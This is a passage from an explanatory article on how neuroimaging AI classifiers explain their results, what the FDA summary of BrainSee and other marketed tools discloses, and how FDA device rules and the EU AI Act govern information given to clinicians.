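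A classification also usually has more than one counterfactual. In the two-volume model, a hippocampal volume of −2 and a ventricular volume of +1 gave a raw number of 2.5. Moving both volumes to the average lowers that number to 0, the border between the two diagnoses, and so does moving only the hippocampal volume, to +0.5. An image of either change would be correct, but a neurologist who saw only the second might conclude that ventricular volume did not affect the result.

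### Written reasons

In 2019, Heinrichs and Eickhoff expected that it would be quite some time before a model could give reasons for a single case in plain language. Models that combine images and language can now write such reasons fluently. They learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, and produce an answer one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the image and the words so far.

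Such a model might write that the woman's hippocampus is small, which suggests Alzheimer's disease. The neurologist can measure the hippocampus to check that it is small. But even if it is, the model could have based its diagnosis on something else. Reports on patients with Alzheimer's disease often mention a small hippocampus, so the model could have learned to write the phrase whenever it gives that diagnosis, even if it based the diagnosis on blur. Muneer and colleagues consider it unresolved whether large medical imaging models reason or only reproduce statistical patterns.

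The order of the diagnosis and the reasons matters too. If the model gives the diagnosis first, the reasons that follow can't have produced it. If it gives the reasons first, they can influence the diagnosis, but the model can still use the whole image, so the diagnosis may depend on something the text leaves out.

Developers can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect what drives its diagnosis by changing the scan. Suppose they blur 100 sharp scans of healthy people and the diagnosis changes to Alzheimer's disease in 30. If only three of those 30 reports mention image quality, the other 27 omit what changed the diagnosis. Developers can also edit a sentence in the reasons, for example from "small hippocampus" to "normal hippocampus", and see whether the model still reaches the same diagnosis. If it nearly always does, the sentence probably had little influence.

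Holm suggests that text beside a heat map could identify which feature of the coloured area affected the classification. This would help if the text accurately described how the model reached its result. Otherwise, the clinician would have a wrong explanation that was more persuasive than the heat map alone.

The neurologist could also question a conversational model as she would a colleague, for example by asking whether it would have given the same diagnosis without the infarct. The swap test would give her better evidence than the reply, which is only more generated text unless the software actually removes the infarct from the scan and runs the model again.

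## What do marketed products and regulators tell the clinician?

A neurologist rarely chooses the methods used to estimate a classifier's uncertainty or explain its results. Her hospital buys a finished product, which comes with instructions for use and, in some cases, a public summary of the evidence the regulator accepted. She can use these documents to answer some of her questions before she opens a scan.

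### What the products do

When Scarpazza and colleagues searched for clinical tools in early 2019, they found eight for neurological disorders and none for psychiatric ones. Two others, both designed mainly to measure the hippocampus, were no longer available. For one of the eight, DIADEM, they list two publications but not the type of scan, sample size or method of validation.

Most of those tools measured or outlined something on the scan, but a newer kind of product makes predictions. In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised BrainSee, which estimates whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. Innolitics' *BrainSee* reproduces the FDA's decision summary. The table compares BrainSee with three of the older products. The entries for the older products come from studies published by early 2019.

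| Product | Task | Scan | Tested on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qure | Detect bleeding and other gross abnormalities | Head CT without contrast agent | 21,095 scans, then 491 more, from sites in India | Medical reports |
| icobrain, head-injury version | Outline bleeding and measure how far the brain has shifted | Head CT | 150 bleeds, among other cases | Experts' outlines |
| NeuroQuant | Measure brain regions | T1-weighted MRI | 116 healthy people and 34 with epilepsy, in one of eight studies | Visual inspection, and tissue samples in 12 cases |
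| BrainSee | Predict Alzheimer's dementia | T1-weighted MRI, plus clinical data | 198 people with mild cognitive impairment | Clinicians' diagnoses over five years |

Triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, gives the clinician the least information. US device rules define it as software that alerts a clinician to a scan but doesn't mark a location on the original image. Scans without an alert stay in the queue, so a radiologist still reads them. The lack of an explanation matters less here than in dementia diagnosis, because the radiologist can check the scan for bleeding herself.

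Software that measures brain volume gives the clinician more to check. NeuroQuant compares the volume of each brain region with that of healthy people, adjusting for age, sex and head size, and reports a percentile. If the 72-year-old woman's hippocampus is at the 4th percentile, about 4% of comparable healthy people have a smaller one. The percentile doesn't mean she has a 96% chance of disease.

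Reports that list many measurements also produce false alarms. In two of the NeuroQuant studies, a scan counted as abnormal if any region of brain tissue was below the 5th percentile or any ventricle was above the 95th. With ten independent measurements, about 40% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. Real brain measurements are correlated, so the true share is probably lower, but one flagged region is still weak evidence.

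Few of the older studies directly compared scanners. In one that did, the developers of icobrain scanned ten people with multiple sclerosis twice on each of three machines. A test like this shows how much a measurement changes when only the scanner is different. The woman's neurologist would want to know this about her hospital's older machine.

### BrainSee in detail

BrainSee combines brain volumes with the patient's age, sex and scores from cognitive assessments, including the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. It returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. A score above 50 means that the patient looks more like people who progressed to dementia than like people who did not.

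| What the neurologist needs | What the FDA summary provides |
|---|---|
| Intended patients | People aged 55 to 95 with a diagnosis of amnestic mild cognitive impairment, which affects memory |
| Scanner | 1.5 or 3 tesla, standard T1-weighted sequence |
| Validation sample | 198 patients from 27 North American sites, of whom 118 progressed |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity 73% (95% confidence interval 65 to 81%), specificity 96% (92 to 100%) |
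| Subgroup results | Numbers of patients by race, sex and age, but no accuracy for any group |
| Explanation | Guidance on reading the score, but no breakdown of what produced it |
| Confidence in one result | A caution that a patient with a score near 50 resembles both groups |
| Rejection of unsuitable scans | Warnings to the clinician about ineligible patients and unreliable inputs, but no automatic check |

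The summary gives the invented patient's neurologist good reason not to use BrainSee. The validation study excluded people with an infarct or stroke and accepted only scans without major motion artefacts. BrainSee is also not for diagnosing mild cognitive impairment, so a doctor would have to make that diagnosis first.

For a patient who does fit, the accuracy figures need some adjustment. The developer excluded another 209 people who met the study's criteria but whose outcome was unknown, usually because they had not completed five years of follow-up. Of those who remained, 60% progressed, whereas 34 to 56% would progress in five years at the yearly rates of 8 to 15% that Vecchio and colleagues cite. If 34% progress, BrainSee's positive predictive value falls from 97% to 91%, and its negative predictive value rises from 71% to 87%. The specificity estimate is also based on only three false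 positives among 80 people. If the true specificity were 92%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the positive predictive value would fall further, to 83%.

The study can't show whether BrainSee works equally well for patients of different ancestry. Of the 198 participants, 178 were White and seven were Black. Three of those seven progressed, and even if the software identified all three, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in Black patients would run from 29% to 100%. The FDA acknowledged this uncertainty and required a post-market study that is to include under-represented ethnic groups, people with less education, people with other illnesses and patients from community clinics. MedPath's *FDA Approves 7-Year Post-Market Study for BrainSee Alzheimer's Progression Prediction Tool* gives its length as seven years. Since the outcome takes five years to observe, a patient who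 joins in 2026 won't have a full result until 2031.

Attribution is harder to judge from the documents. In Alzforum's *FDA Approves BrainSee, AI Software That Purportedly Predicts AD*, Nick Fox of University College London wonders how much of the output depends on shrinkage of the hippocampus alone, a routine measure long known to predict decline. The FDA summary lists the inputs without their weights. The validation study also didn't compare BrainSee with the cognitive scores alone, so it doesn't show how much the scan adds.

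The FDA tells clinicians to interpret the score together with a standard neurological assessment, which normally includes memory tests. But the score already contains the results of such tests, so a neurologist could easily count poor memory twice.

The caution about scores near 50 is useful, but the scale runs between two groups of patients and has no score for someone who resembles neither. The summary doesn't report calibration. Fifteen clinicians tried the software in a simulated clinic, and most completed all eight critical tasks, but there were three errors in which a user misunderstood the output or the product's purpose.

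### Why the FDA treats image software as a device

Some decision-support software escapes device regulation in the United States. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, which come from a law of 2016, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
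3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Every neuroimaging classifier fails the first condition, as does software that only measures a structure or improves an image. A program that analyzes the woman's MRI is therefore a device, but one that matches a radiologist's written finding of a small hippocampus to a clinical guideline may be exempt if it meets the other conditions. Adding a heat map to the MRI program would not make it exempt, however good the map is.

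For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of how the software works, the sites and patients its data came from, and any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. It also recommends showing what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, and how the software applied its logic to her. These recommendations come close to covering the three questions about suitability, attribution and error. But they are meant for software whose makers want it to stay outside device regulation, so they don't apply to products that analyze scans, and they aren't binding. A hospital could still use them as a list of questions for a vendor.

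The FDA also believes that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation properly, and that time pressure increases automation bias. Its definition of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A bleeding detector could cause the second error by failing to flag a bleed.

The requirements for a medical device depend on its type. BrainSee was the first of its type, so the FDA wrote new requirements for software that predicts the course of mild cognitive impairment. Developers must test such software on data that are independent of the training data and representative of ordinary patients. The labelling must describe the patients used for training and testing, report the results, and name any groups for whom the software may perform poorly or has not been validated. Patients must get an explanation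 of the output and of the risks if it is wrong. The FDA's requirements do not include a feature-level explanation, a measure of uncertainty for each case or an automatic check on the scan.

The requirement for representative data is less strict than it sounds. The FDA authorised BrainSee on a sample that was 90% White and excluded anyone with a stroke, then relied on labelling and the later study to address the gaps. That may be a reasonable way to avoid years of delay, but clinicians will be using the product before the study's results are available.

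In January 2025 the FDA also published draft recommendations for AI-enabled devices in general. They include a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. A card makes these facts easier to find, but it can't include results for a subgroup if the developer never measured them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. This covers most software that helps diagnose disease. The developer's instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people and describe the input data it needs.

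The Act requires the developer to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and override it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. Lawmakers kept medical devices in the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, although they removed machinery from it.

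Three other changes affect what a neurologist will eventually receive:

- A product already on the market before the deadline escapes the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. If a developer sells the first copy of a classifier in 2027, hospitals could still buy the same model in 2030 without the new information. This gives developers a reason to leave an old model alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include software for some public hospitals.
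- By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because other product law already gives equal or better protection. The duties on user information and human oversight are among those it may limit, provided that overall protection doesn't fall.
- Developers and hospitals may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. For hospitals, this is a permission and not a duty.

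Hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, although the European Union now says explicitly that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them. The right applies only to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and medical devices aren't automatically on that list. The woman therefore probably couldn't use it to demand an explanation of her 0.87. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so the right might cover some bleeding detectors, depending on how authorities interpret that entry.

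### What a developer may leave unanswered

The table sets the neurologist's three questions against the US requirements for products like BrainSee and the EU duties that start in 2028.

| Question | United States | European Union | What may stay unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model suit this patient and scan? | Describe the training and test patients and name groups without validation | State accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | How accurate the model is for people like her |
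| Which features drove the result? | No specific requirement | Describe any features that help to explain the output | The whole question |
| Can the system signal that it may be wrong? | Explain how to interpret the output and the risks of misreading it | Give users what they need to interpret and override the output | How uncertain the model is about her scan |

Both sets of rules help most with judging whether a product is suitable for a patient. Even so, a developer can comply by stating that nobody has validated the product in people with a stroke. The neurologist then knows not to rely on the score, but the developer doesn't have to find out how the product performs in such patients. A regulator can order that research, as the FDA did when it required the BrainSee study to include people with other illnesses.

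According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, regulators ask for meaningful information about a system's logic but do not necessarily require a particular method of explanation. This is sensible because some popular heat maps performed poorly on brain scans, and a rule requiring heat maps could have led hospitals to use misleading ones.

The lack of a requirement on uncertainty is harder to defend. Developers can already measure how many of a classifier's errors its warnings catch, and a regulator could ask for that figure without prescribing how the warnings work. The EU's requirement that users be able to interpret the output might come to include something similar once the standards are ready. For now, a developer could meet the specific requirements in the table with a classifier that returns 0.87 for a blurred scan with an old infarct and gives no warning about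 the blur or the infarct.
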